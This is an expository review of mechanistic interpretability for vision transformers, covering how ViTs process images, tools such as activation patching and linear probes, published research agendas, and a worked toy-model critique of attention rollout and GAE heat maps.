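# Open problems in explaining vision transformers, and the research proposed to solve them

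## How a vision transformer works and what there is to explain

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, by then the standard architecture for text, to images by replacing words with patches and changing as little else as possible. Vision transformers now classify photographs, match pictures with captions and supply image features to larger systems. Researchers know exactly what operations these networks perform, but mostly do not know why a given picture leads to a given output or what the millions of numbers computed along the way mean.

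Interpretability is the field that works on such questions, and its mechanistic branch studies what happens inside a network as well as its outputs. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls this branch "still emerging" for vision transformers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that most research deals with the finished image features and the classifier on top of them, while studies of the backbone, the network that produces those features, remain at an early stage.

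### One image through the network

A ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches, cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned matrix turns them into a vector, the patch token, which also has 768 entries in this model. The network then adds a learned position vector to each token. These position vectors hold no information about rows and columns before training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close together have similar position vectors. The network also puts another learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence, which makes 197 tokens.

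The sequence passes through 12 layers. Each layer updates it in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))$$

$$z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the table of all 197 token vectors after layer $\ell$, LN (layer normalisation) rescales each vector, MSA is multihead self-attention, and MLP is a small two-layer network that transforms each token separately. MSA and the MLP each add their output to the token vectors, and the running sum for each token is called its residual stream. After the last layer, a classifier uses the CLS token to compute a score, or logit, for each class.

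Attention needs a closer look. Each layer has 12 attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each a vector of 64 numbers, and combines them as follows:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value in the head's output for token $i$. It is large when the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one. Another matrix maps the outputs of the 12 heads back to 768 entries, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

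Only attention moves information between patches; the MLP blocks refine each token separately. Murphy (2026) starts his analysis from this fact in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*. In a ViT-B/16, the CLS token starts out identical for every image, and without the attention blocks it would also finish identical for every image. Any information about the image that the classifier uses must therefore reach it through attention.

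It is hard to explain the network from its attention weights alone, because there are so many and each reveals little. Twelve layers of 12 heads produce 144 matrices, each 197 by 197, or about 5.6 million weights for a single image. A large $A_{ij}$ shows that token $i$ took in much of token $j$'s value vector, but not what that vector contained or whether any later layer used it. The same problem came up earlier with text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers began to draw attention patterns as explanations of language models, and how a dispute followed in 2019 over whether attention explains a model at all.

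A token's position is also a less reliable guide to its content than it appears. Each layer of an older convolutional network combines only neighbouring positions, whereas attention in a vision transformer can move information between any two tokens from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already span most of the image while others stay local, and that the distance grows with depth. By layer 8, a token that began as one square of sky may hold information from anywhere in the image, and some patch tokens, the outlier tokens, lose most of their local content.

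The additive design lets researchers examine how much each attention head and MLP block added to a class score. Apart from constant offsets, the final CLS vector equals its starting value plus 144 contributions from attention heads and 12 from MLP blocks. But each contribution depends on those before it, so a head that adds almost nothing directly may still affect the score a great deal through what it passes to later layers.

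### Three families of models

Three ways of training a vision transformer recur in the research. The three use nearly the same architecture but produce different kinds of output, so what there is to explain also differs.

*Supervised classifiers* learn from labelled images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on collections ranging from ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, to an in-house Google set of 303 million images. Training adjusts the network so that the classifier on the CLS token gives the right label. Researchers then usually try to explain one class score.

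*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained *CLIP* on 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, trained together to identify which of the $N \times N$ possible pairings in a batch of $N$ pairs are real. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The batch size was 32,768, which gives over a billion pairings per batch. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of the class names or descriptions and picks the closest. Because CLIP's output is a similarity between two inputs, a heat map method built for single-input models can mislead, as *Metonymic Circuits* notes. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of the model.

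*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trains a vision transformer on 142 million images without labels or captions. It uses a student network and a teacher network, where the teacher is a slowly moving average of past versions of the student. The two receive different crops of the same image, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's output for the CLS token. A second objective hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches. DINOv2 therefore trains its patch tokens directly, whereas a supervised classifier or CLIP trains them only through their effect on the CLS token. Without the patch objective, a segmentation score (the overlap between predicted and true regions) fell from 47.1 to 44.2.

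DINOv2 has no classifier. To test it, Oquab and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features, which reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet for the Base model. Anyone who wants to explain a DINOv2 "decision" has to add such a classifier or choose some internal quantity to explain instead.

The models have also grown. The original ViT-B has 86 million parameters, and the largest DINOv2 has 1.1 billion. The largest version of its successor, presented in *DINOv3* by Siméoni and colleagues (2025), has 6.7 billion parameters in 40 layers, according to the comparison in *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). The largest DINOv2 also has 40 layers, each with 24 heads, and uses 14-pixel patches. For the same 224-pixel image, it produces 960 attention matrices containing about 63 million attention weights in total.

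### Where, how and what

Photographs of freight cars in ImageNet often show graffiti, and classifiers have learned this association. The example helps distinguish three kinds of explanation that are easy to confuse.

- A *heat map* shows which regions mattered. For a freight car it might light up the painted side of the wagon. It would not settle whether the paint counted, or the metal panel underneath.
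- A *circuit* shows which components did the work. Its parts may be attention heads and MLP blocks, or finer units, together with the connections between them.
- *Features* are an account of what the internal activity stands for. One pattern of activity might respond to graffiti wherever it appears, another to wheels.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) combines the last two. It extracts features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite internal activity as a sum of a few dictionary items, and then traces how the features feed one another. For one image, the "freight car" feature near the end of a supervised model drew on three features from the layer before: graffiti, container and wheel. A heat map alone could not have shown this, since graffiti and container occupy much the same patches. However, a person has to decide what each feature means,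 usually by looking at the images that activate it most, and this introduces a source of error that heat maps don't have.

### Tools for checking an explanation

All three kinds can look convincing and still be false. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. For a heat map, one would expect that hiding the highest-scoring patches lowers the class score more than hiding the others. For circuits, the residual replacement study uses a formula:

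$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the quantity to explain (such as a class score), $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component neutralised. If the score is 10 for the full model, 8 for the circuit alone and 2 with everything neutralised, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness should be compared with a baseline, because even randomly chosen features scored 30.2% in the supervised model, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

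*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. In the freight car case, the experimenters fixed the graffiti feature at its median value over the dataset, and did the same for features behind similar shortcuts in other classes. The model got better at distinguishing images of the real class from images that contain only the misleading item (from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848.

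*Activation patching* replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the corresponding value from another run. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on a white grid. The model answers 2 for an image with a square and a rectangle, and 1 when the rectangle is removed. When they copied the rectangle's token from the first run into the second at an early layer, the answer changed from 1 to 2. Patching also works on photographs. Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, found a single head where patching the CLS token's entry changed the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie".

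A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on internal activity to test what information that activity contains. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the count from single tokens. By the middle layers, a probe on the CLS token was right more than 90% of the time.

Patching the CLS token in those layers left the output unchanged, which suggests that the model does not use the answer probes can read there. Patching it changed the output only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the shapes' tokens, yet copying the square's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run still changed the answer to 2, although the same square was present in both images. In the final layers, probes on the shapes' tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the output.

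Some of this follows from the architecture, because no path leads from a patch token to the classifier after the last attention block. The middle-layer result is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one small model, 1,000 synthetic images and 20 patched pairs, and with three or four shapes the answer after patching was often below the true count. A linear probe can also miss information that is stored nonlinearly. The lesson for reading other studies is still that a probe shows only that information is present, and that an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

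### Why methods from language models do not carry over directly

Most of these tools were first developed for language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) points out that the leading methods for tracing circuits through connections were developed and tested only on language models, and calls the transfer to images "non-trivial". The architecture is almost identical, and the difficulty comes mainly from the inputs.

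A language model takes in and predicts entries from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000 word pieces, so a researcher can translate an internal vector into words by passing it through the model's own output matrix. Image patches have no such list. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could count as "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes can serve as a makeshift vocabulary, and this sometimes works. When Joseph passed every patch token from a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet through the classifier meant for the CLS token, it labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet. In another picture, however, it labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel.

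Text also has a reading order. In the usual language model, attention runs only from each word to the words before it, which rules out half the possible routes for information. In a vision transformer, attention runs in both directions between all patches, so it can be unclear which way information is flowing. Some well-known findings about language models lose their meaning without a reading order. For example, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next, have no obvious counterpart in an image.

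Another difficulty is the number of tokens. Circuit studies of language models typically use short sentences of a handful of tokens, while a vision transformer processes hundreds of patches. The residual replacement study averages each feature over all tokens, which made the computation about 200 times faster but discards the interactions between particular patches, including those with the CLS token. These interactions are a large part of what one would like to understand.

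Controlled comparisons are harder to make with photographs than with text. A language researcher can isolate a task with a template sentence and change one name in it. In a photograph, it is hard to change one object without changing anything else, and a model may use different computations to assign the same label to two pictures of the same class. Huang and Chang made a controlled comparison by drawing every shape so that it exactly filled whole patches.

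## The research agendas proposed since 2022

Since the end of 2022, researchers have published several lists of what remains to be explained in vision transformers. Some of these researchers want to explain single decisions to users, mostly with heat maps, while others want to reverse-engineer the network component by component. They therefore differ on what counts as a gap, and their lists overlap less than one might expect.

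### Nanda's concrete problems

Neel Nanda, a specialist in language models, began a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* at the end of 2022. The eighth post, *200 COP in MI*, covers image models in 18 numbered items. In item 7.2, on vision transformers, Nanda asks whether researchers can combine the techniques developed for transformer circuits with those developed for image circuits, and which of them transfer.

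Much of the earliest circuit research dealt with images, but the models were convolutional, above all InceptionV1, which Chris Olah and a team at OpenAI studied neuron by neuron. Their main tool was feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step so that a chosen neuron activates more strongly. This works because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. The team also reverse-engineered a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters. They understood it well enough to write the weights by hand, insert them into the model and recover most of the original performance, which is a much stricter test of an explanation than checking whether it looks plausible.

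Vision transformers take images as input, as InceptionV1 does, but share their architecture with language models. Researchers who studied InceptionV1 had no tools for analysing attention heads or the residual stream, because that model has neither, and researchers who studied language models had no use for feature visualisation on pixels. Nanda suggested starting with the attention patterns of heads in the first layers, feature visualisation of the neurons, and direct logit attribution, which measures how much each neuron of the final layer adds directly to a class score. All three methods take little compute, but none of them involves intervening on the model.

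Nanda expected stricter tests to be more difficult. One item is to apply causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, to the curve circuit. The method checks a claimed circuit by replacing activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the claim is true. Nanda thought extending it to images would take significant conceptual work, for lack of precisely controlled inputs.

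He saw working on images as a way to learn how much effort would be wasted if the field switched to a new architecture, and whether understanding one model makes the next one easier to understand. He was also curious how models represent images and text in a shared space. But he warned that image models were outside his expertise, and guessed that, other things being equal, additional effort should go to language models.

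### What a 2023 review found missing

In *Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) sorted existing explanation methods into five groups and ended with a list of gaps. They noted that researchers had worked far more on feature attribution, which scores the parts of one input, than on feature visualisation. They wanted more work on visualisation because it reveals something about how the model works in general.

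Kashefi and colleagues also asked for scrutiny of attention weights. They doubted that the weights, which are one step in a long series of nonlinear operations, suffice to explain a decision. Another problem is how to combine the heads of a layer. Some methods take the mean over heads, others the maximum or minimum. Suppose that one of 12 heads gives a dog's ear a weight of 0.6 and the other 11 give it none. The ear then scores 0.05 by the mean, 0.6 by the maximum and 0 by the minimum, so it can look decisive or irrelevant depending on the researcher's choice of method. The mean also treats all heads as equally important, which they are not.

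The most specific complaint concerns pruning, which removes parts of a network, or some of its tokens, to save computation. Several pruning methods discard patches that appear uninformative, and one can read the surviving patches as an explanation of what the model needs. Kashefi and colleagues compared the published figures for six methods applied to DeiT-S, a small supervised vision transformer. The developers reported computation savings for five of the six, between 35% and 48%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points. But most of them offered only example pictures as evidence of explanatory value.

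Pictures of the kept patches are weak evidence here. DynamicViT tends to keep patches near the centre of the image, and Kashefi and colleagues consider this reasonable because most objects are there. But a rule that always kept the centre, without using the model, would produce similar pictures. A pruning method would have to do better than that rule in a quantitative test. At least one method, Vision DiffMask, has been tested quantitatively. It trains small gates in each layer to find the patches that can be masked without changing the model's output, and its developers checked the resulting maps by removing patches and measuring the effect.

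Kashefi and colleagues also wanted benchmarks beyond classification, and more work on models that generate images or combine them with text. They found very little research that used explanations to debug a vision transformer or make it fairer, although researchers often cite these aims to justify the field.

Some problems on the list were still open two years later. Wan and colleagues found that most evaluation toolkits measure how well an explanation locates the important region, and that no unified framework exists for concept-based explanations. Standard protocols for comparing different kinds of explanations were also still underdeveloped.

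### Joseph's questions about mechanisms

Joseph published her list in collaboration with Nanda on 13 March 2024. It ranges from exercises for newcomers, such as browsing attention heads for recurring patterns, to research projects of uncertain length. Most of her questions are about the network itself, whereas Kashefi and colleagues mostly wanted better explanation methods.

The central question is how local information in the patches reaches the CLS token. Attention is the only route, but that alone does not establish which heads carry what information, from which patches, at which depth. Joseph asked for a circuit-level breakdown. She also asked why CLIP's patch tokens hold global information in the upper layers, and how the model computes it from local patches.

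Darcet and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding a few blank tokens, called register tokens, to a vision transformer makes its attention maps much cleaner. Joseph also asked what these tokens store. She proposed training linear probes and a sparse autoencoder on them, looking for heads that specialise in attending to them, and removing a few of the tokens to see what stops working.

Joseph also asked whether vision transformers have induction heads, which appear in language models with at least two layers. Because images have no reading order, she left open what the visual counterpart would be, and suspected that it might vary with the training objective. A model trained to reconstruct hidden patches could develop different mechanisms from one trained to classify. Researchers have to define a visual induction head before looking for one, and the definition needs to be precise because many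 heads could satisfy a loose one.

The question about training is related to this one. When induction heads form in a language model, the training loss shows a bump, which researchers call a phase transition. Joseph asked whether vision transformers go through similar sudden changes. Praneet Suresh, who worked on the software described below, had found it convenient to track how well a model reconstructs images during training and to look at the reconstructions.

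Joseph described the belief that CLIP is easier to interpret than a plain classifier as an unproven intuition. The reasoning is that a caption such as "the tabby cat sat on the window" carries more detail than the label "tabby cat", so learning from captions might lead to more cleanly separated internal features. She suggested comparing the images that most activate each model's neurons, and applying the logit lens, which she had used to label the cat and toilet patches, to both models. A fair comparison would be difficult because CLIP was trained on far more images than an ImageNet classifier, so a difference between the two might come from the amount of data rather than the captions.

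Some of the projects Joseph proposed build on her preliminary results. She asked whether the attention head that had switched a prediction from cat to dog also determines the prediction for other pictures that contain both animals, and what the rest of the circuit is. She called a patch to the right of the dog a scratchpad token, and proposed probing it at each layer for information about the two animals. Another proposal was to restrict attention to one direction, as in a language model, and observe how information then flows.

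### The Prisma software

Joseph's post also introduced Prisma, an open-source library for such experiments. It adapts TransformerLens, Nanda's library for language models, which Nanda had suggested extending to vision transformers. Researchers can attach functions called hooks to points inside the network to record or overwrite values while the model runs, so activation patching and ablation take a few lines of code.

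The first version supported standard vision transformers, a small CLIP model and a video transformer. It came with nine toy models of one to four layers, some without MLP blocks. One toy model uses patches of 32 pixels, so each attention matrix has only 50 rows and 50 columns, small enough to inspect on a screen. In the first layer of a model with matrices of this size, Joseph saw heads with regular patterns that picked out corners, edges, or particular rows and columns.

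A commenter was surprised at how poorly Prisma's logit lens worked on early layers. Joseph replied that the layers might encode information in different directions, which could make the lens's readings misleading. She recommended checking them with a tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer.

A year later, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Prisma* that a lack of accessible tools and pre-trained weights had held back research on vision. By then the library gave access to more than 75 image and video transformers and included more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders. It also had tools for analysing circuits and for training transcoders, which use a sparse dictionary to imitate an MLP block. The library makes it easier to try a method on several models, which is necessary for answering Nanda's question about transfer.

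### Newer agendas, from 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues ask more broadly whether findings transfer between architectures. Most current methods come from work on language models, so the findings might be specific to transformers or might apply to neural networks in general. Circuit analysis began with convolutional networks, but the versions developed for transformers do not apply directly to convolutional networks. In recurrent models, researchers have to trace cause and effect through a state that the model keeps updating. Researchers also still lack a mechanistic understanding of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps.

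Vision transformers are a useful intermediate case because they have the components of a language model. If a method fails on a vision transformer, missing components cannot be the reason, as they could be with a recurrent network.

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the agenda to multimodal models, including models that generate text from images, models such as CLIP that compare the two, and models that generate images from text. It derives open challenges from how these models differ from language models. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the scarcity of work on multimodal models to the lack of good methods for corrupting an image, a step that causal analysis requires. Nanda foresaw much the same difficulty for causal scrubbing.

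Workshop calls give a rougher picture of research priorities, because they are deliberately inclusive and list the topics organisers would accept without ranking them. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised the *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (MIV) workshop at CVPR 2025, a large computer vision conference. Its website describes mechanistic interpretability as "underutilized in computer vision". The HOW workshop's *Call for Papers* for CVPR 2026 has nearly the same wording but invites work on the "scientific understanding" of vision models and omits the word "mechanistic". The eXCV workshop's 2025 call, *Explainable Computer Vision*, includes the evaluation of explanations and work beyond classification among its topics. Kashefi and colleagues had called for both in 2023.

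Few of the agendas state what result would settle a question, so most of the criteria below are inferred from the agendas' proposed tests.

| Question | Who asked it | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit techniques transfer to vision transformers, and which break? | Nanda | For each technique, a result on a vision transformer that an intervention confirms or refutes |
| Do attention weights explain decisions, and how should one combine heads? | Kashefi and colleagues | A combination rule whose top-scoring patches change the output most when hidden, on several models |
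| Do pruning methods yield faithful explanations? | Kashefi and colleagues | Better faithfulness scores than a simple rule such as keeping the centre |
| Can explanations help to debug models or make them fairer? | Kashefi and colleagues | A repair guided by an explanation that beats repairs made without one |
| How does local patch information reach the CLS token? | Joseph | Named heads and connections that reproduce most of the class score on their own |
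| What do register tokens store? | Joseph | A description of their content, plus evidence from removal that the model uses it |
| Does vision have induction heads? | Joseph | A definition that needs no reading order, and heads that satisfy it and affect the output |
| Does training show phase transitions? | Joseph | A sudden change that coincides with a new mechanism and recurs in repeated runs |
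| Is CLIP easier to interpret than a plain classifier? | Joseph | A measure chosen in advance, applied to models of equal size trained on the same images |
| How can one corrupt an image in a controlled way? | Rudman | Edits that change one object or property and leave the rest intact |
| Are the findings specific to transformers? | Barez and colleagues | Comparable mechanisms, tested by intervention, in networks of different design |

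### Does vision deserve priority?

A commenter on Joseph's post objected to her calling it "crucial" for interpretability to keep up with multimodal systems. The commenter argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so the main task was to show that it could work at all. The commenter compared this to fusion power, saying that many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but that is no reason to study how to build them abroad before anyone has a working one. The commenter still thought some work on images was a reasonable way to diversify research and check for unexpected obstacles.

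Much depends on whether images contain such obstacles. One reply cited bidirectional attention and differences in how models process words and patches. These differences mean that methods need adapting, but they do not show that this has to happen now, which was the point in dispute.

Another commenter gave two reasons why general insights might be easier to find in image models. First, an image model tends to be far smaller than a language model with comparably impressive performance, so there is less to interpret. Second, the correct output is known exactly for some image models. An image autoencoder, for instance, should return the picture it received, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word of a text.

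The other reason is that images come with fewer ready-made concepts, so studying vision models would force researchers to learn how to handle features without names. Researchers who study language models tend to look for things that already have names, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and count a feature as interpretable when it matches a familiar category. The commenter expected much of what these models do to fall outside such categories.

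Both reasons apply less well to vision transformers than to image models in general. The commenter was thinking mainly of models that generate or reconstruct images, and conceded that a classifier's classes already provide familiar categories. The argument about concepts applies better to DINOv2, which learns without labels. The argument about size still holds for a ViT-B but is weaker for the largest DINOv3 model.

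Joseph went further and suggested that language might be the special case. People have already divided the world into words in the text a language model processes, so part of the interpretation is done in advance. A method that works on raw perception might therefore also work on language, though the reverse need not hold. She described this as an intuition she had yet to formalise. She largely conceded the original objection and wrote that it might change how she presented the project.

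Participants argued separately over the claim that the field had produced nothing useful. One said interpretability had explained in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but two others doubted this. The objector then said that a method should do some specific thing better than existing methods, at least in a test bed. In the objector's view, interpretability in the broad sense often meets this standard, but mechanistic interpretability almost never does. Switching off a graffiti feature to correct a classifier's judgement of freight cars could meet this standard, but only if it worked better than simpler remedies, such as retraining on better-chosen images.

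In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph wrote that she was "pretty bearish" on prioritizing research on language models over other modalities, and noted that FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, took the same view. Researchers well beyond vision have since taken up the question of usefulness. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned their *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 around the debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches" to the field.

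## Heat maps that carry relevance back through the layers

Kashefi and colleagues doubted that attention weights are enough to explain a decision, and pointed out that the result depends on how one combines the heads. Both problems arise in methods that combine all of a network's attention matrices into one heat map by estimating, layer by layer, how much each patch contributed to the CLS token. The most influential of these methods, Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), appeared in 2021. Several groups published fixes or criticisms in 2026.

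### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention explains the behaviour of language models. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it does not, while Wiegreffe and Pinter took a more favourable view. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) agreed that attention should not be equated with explanation, but thought it could still offer plausible interpretations, and they set out to fix one specific defect.

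Attention weights in later layers are hard to relate to the input because each layer mixes information between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, the CLS token spread its attention almost evenly over the sentence. By then each token held information from many words, so a large weight on the fifth token no longer meant that the fifth word mattered most. One has to trace the weights back to the first layer to explain a decision in terms of the input.

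### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's simpler method, does this in three steps. It averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, mixes the average $W$ with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each entry of $R$ sums the strengths of all the paths from an input token to an output token, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it. The heat map is the row for the CLS token, reshaped into the patch grid.

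A toy network with three tokens (CLS, a dog patch and a grass patch) shows what the method captures and misses. Each token holds one number, its evidence for the class "dog", which starts at 0 for CLS, 2 for the dog patch and −1 for the grass patch. The network has no MLP blocks. Layer 1 has one head, and layer 2 has two, A and B. Head B attends like any other head, but the network multiplies its output by zero. The final number in the CLS token is the class score, so only the CLS row of each attention matrix matters in layer 2.

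| Receiving token | Weight on CLS | Weight on dog | Weight on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, dog | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, grass | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, head A, CLS | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Layer 2, head B, CLS | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Averaging heads A and B gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and mixing in the identity matrix changes these to 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. The same mixing in layer 1 gives the rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The dog patch scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.265, and the grass patch scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.335.

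Rollout wrongly ranks the grass above the dog. The toy network is linear, so one can calculate the true contributions exactly. The dog patch adds 2.68 to the class score and the grass patch subtracts 1.06, for a total of 1.62. Much of the error comes from head B, which attends to the grass but has no effect on the score. Averaging treats every head as equally important. With head A alone, the two rollout scores would swap, but the grass would still get a positive score because attention weights are never negative. Rollout would also produce the same map for the class "cat", because its calculation doesn't depend on the class.

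The evidence for rollout came from text. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights in the last layer was 0.29. Rollout raised it to 0.71. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of 100 sentences, rollout raised the correlation with input gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13. They also tested attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the maximum flow. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

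The equal split between attention and residual stream is another assumption, and it fits vision transformers poorly. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that the residual connections mainly preserve the CLS token in the lower layers and the patch tokens in the higher ones. The right split therefore depends on the layer and the token.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses rollout, on the grounds that it stays closer to the network's own routing than gradient-based methods do, but concedes that its maps are not specific to a class. This is a reasonable defence of rollout as a summary of the attention matrices, but it does not help a user who wants to know why the network answered "dog".

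### How GAE uses gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, tied the map to a class by weighting attention with its gradient. The gradient $\nabla A$ measures how much the class score would rise for a tiny increase in each attention weight. GAE multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and only then averages over heads:

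$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. Chefer and colleagues chose gradients because earlier research on text showed that heads differ in importance, so a plain average distorts the map.

In the toy network, the three tokens hold 0.4, 3.0 and −1.2 after layer 1. These are also the gradients for head A, since extra weight on a token brings in more of that token's value. Multiplying them by head A's weights gives 0.08, 1.5 and −0.36, and the negative value is set to zero. Head B has no effect on the score, so its gradients are all zero. The averages over the two heads are 0.04, 0.75 and 0.

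In layer 1, the only positive products are those for attention to the dog patch: 0.96 from the CLS token, 0.6 from the dog patch itself and 0.12 from the grass patch. The updates then give the dog patch 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 2.20, where 1.6 is the dog patch's relevance to itself after layer 1.

| Patch | True contribution | Rollout | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | +2.68 | 0.265 | 2.20 |
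| Grass | −1.06 | 0.335 | 0 |

GAE picks the right patch and ignores the idle head, but it also treats the grass as irrelevant. Without the grass, the dog score would have been about 65% higher. Someone trying to find out why a network was unsure would need to see that the grass lowered the score.

Neither method covers the whole computation. Rollout ignores the value vectors. GAE accounts for them indirectly, because the gradient depends on what each token would contribute, but the gradient gives only a linear approximation around the current input. Both methods also carry relevance from one layer to the next as if the MLP blocks and layer normalisation left it unchanged. Later MLP blocks affect GAE's gradients, but neither method divides relevance among the operations inside an MLP block.

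*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, had done more of this. Its method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backward and divides it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed, so that the total stays fixed. If a token supplied three quarters of a unit's input, it receives three quarters of that unit's relevance. GAE replaces LRP's values with the raw attention weights. This made the method easier to implement and let Chefer and colleagues extend it to models in which text attends to images.

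### What the multiplication contributes

GAE has since spread well beyond photographs, for instance to ultrasound images of biopsies and detectors of faked audio. In September 2026, Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, asked what its formula actually computes. For two layers, the updates multiply out to

$$(I + \bar{A}_2)(I + \bar{A}_1) = I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$$

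The identity drops out of the heat map, leaving a sum of single layers and a product of layers. In the toy network, the sum accounts for 1.71 of the dog patch's 2.20 and the product for the other 0.49.

Cui and Fan object to adding single-layer terms to products of layers. The matrices in rollout contain proportions, which can be multiplied. GAE weights the matrices by gradients, so their entries become contributions to the output and have its units. If a network predicted a length in metres, the single-layer terms would be in metres and the products of two layers in square metres, so their sum would have no physical meaning.

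To see the objection's practical effect, suppose every token in the toy network held ten times as much evidence, with the attention weights unchanged. The true contributions would all grow tenfold and keep their proportions. In GAE, the sum would rise tenfold to 17.1 but the product would rise a hundredfold to 48.8, increasing the product's share from 22% to 74%. With more patches, this shift could change the order in which GAE ranks them. Cui and Fan demonstrate such a reversal in a three-layer toy model by replacing inputs of about 0.01 with inputs in the hundreds.

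To see which case applies in practice, Cui and Fan ran ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images and collected all 2.3 billion gradient-weighted attention values. The mean was 0.000021, and only about one value in 16,000 reached 0.01. Products of such small numbers are close to zero. The mean is only a rough guide, because it pools the CLS rows with rows that matter less for the map. For a more direct test, they dropped the products from GAE and used the plain sum. Removing tokens in the order given by each map produced nearly identical results.

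The CLS row of the plain sum contains only the CLS token's direct attention to each position. If a wheel patch passes information to a neighbouring patch, and the CLS token then attends to that neighbour, this route appears only in the products. On ViT-Base, GAE therefore captures almost none of the information that travels between patches, even though the layers are multiplied in order to follow it.

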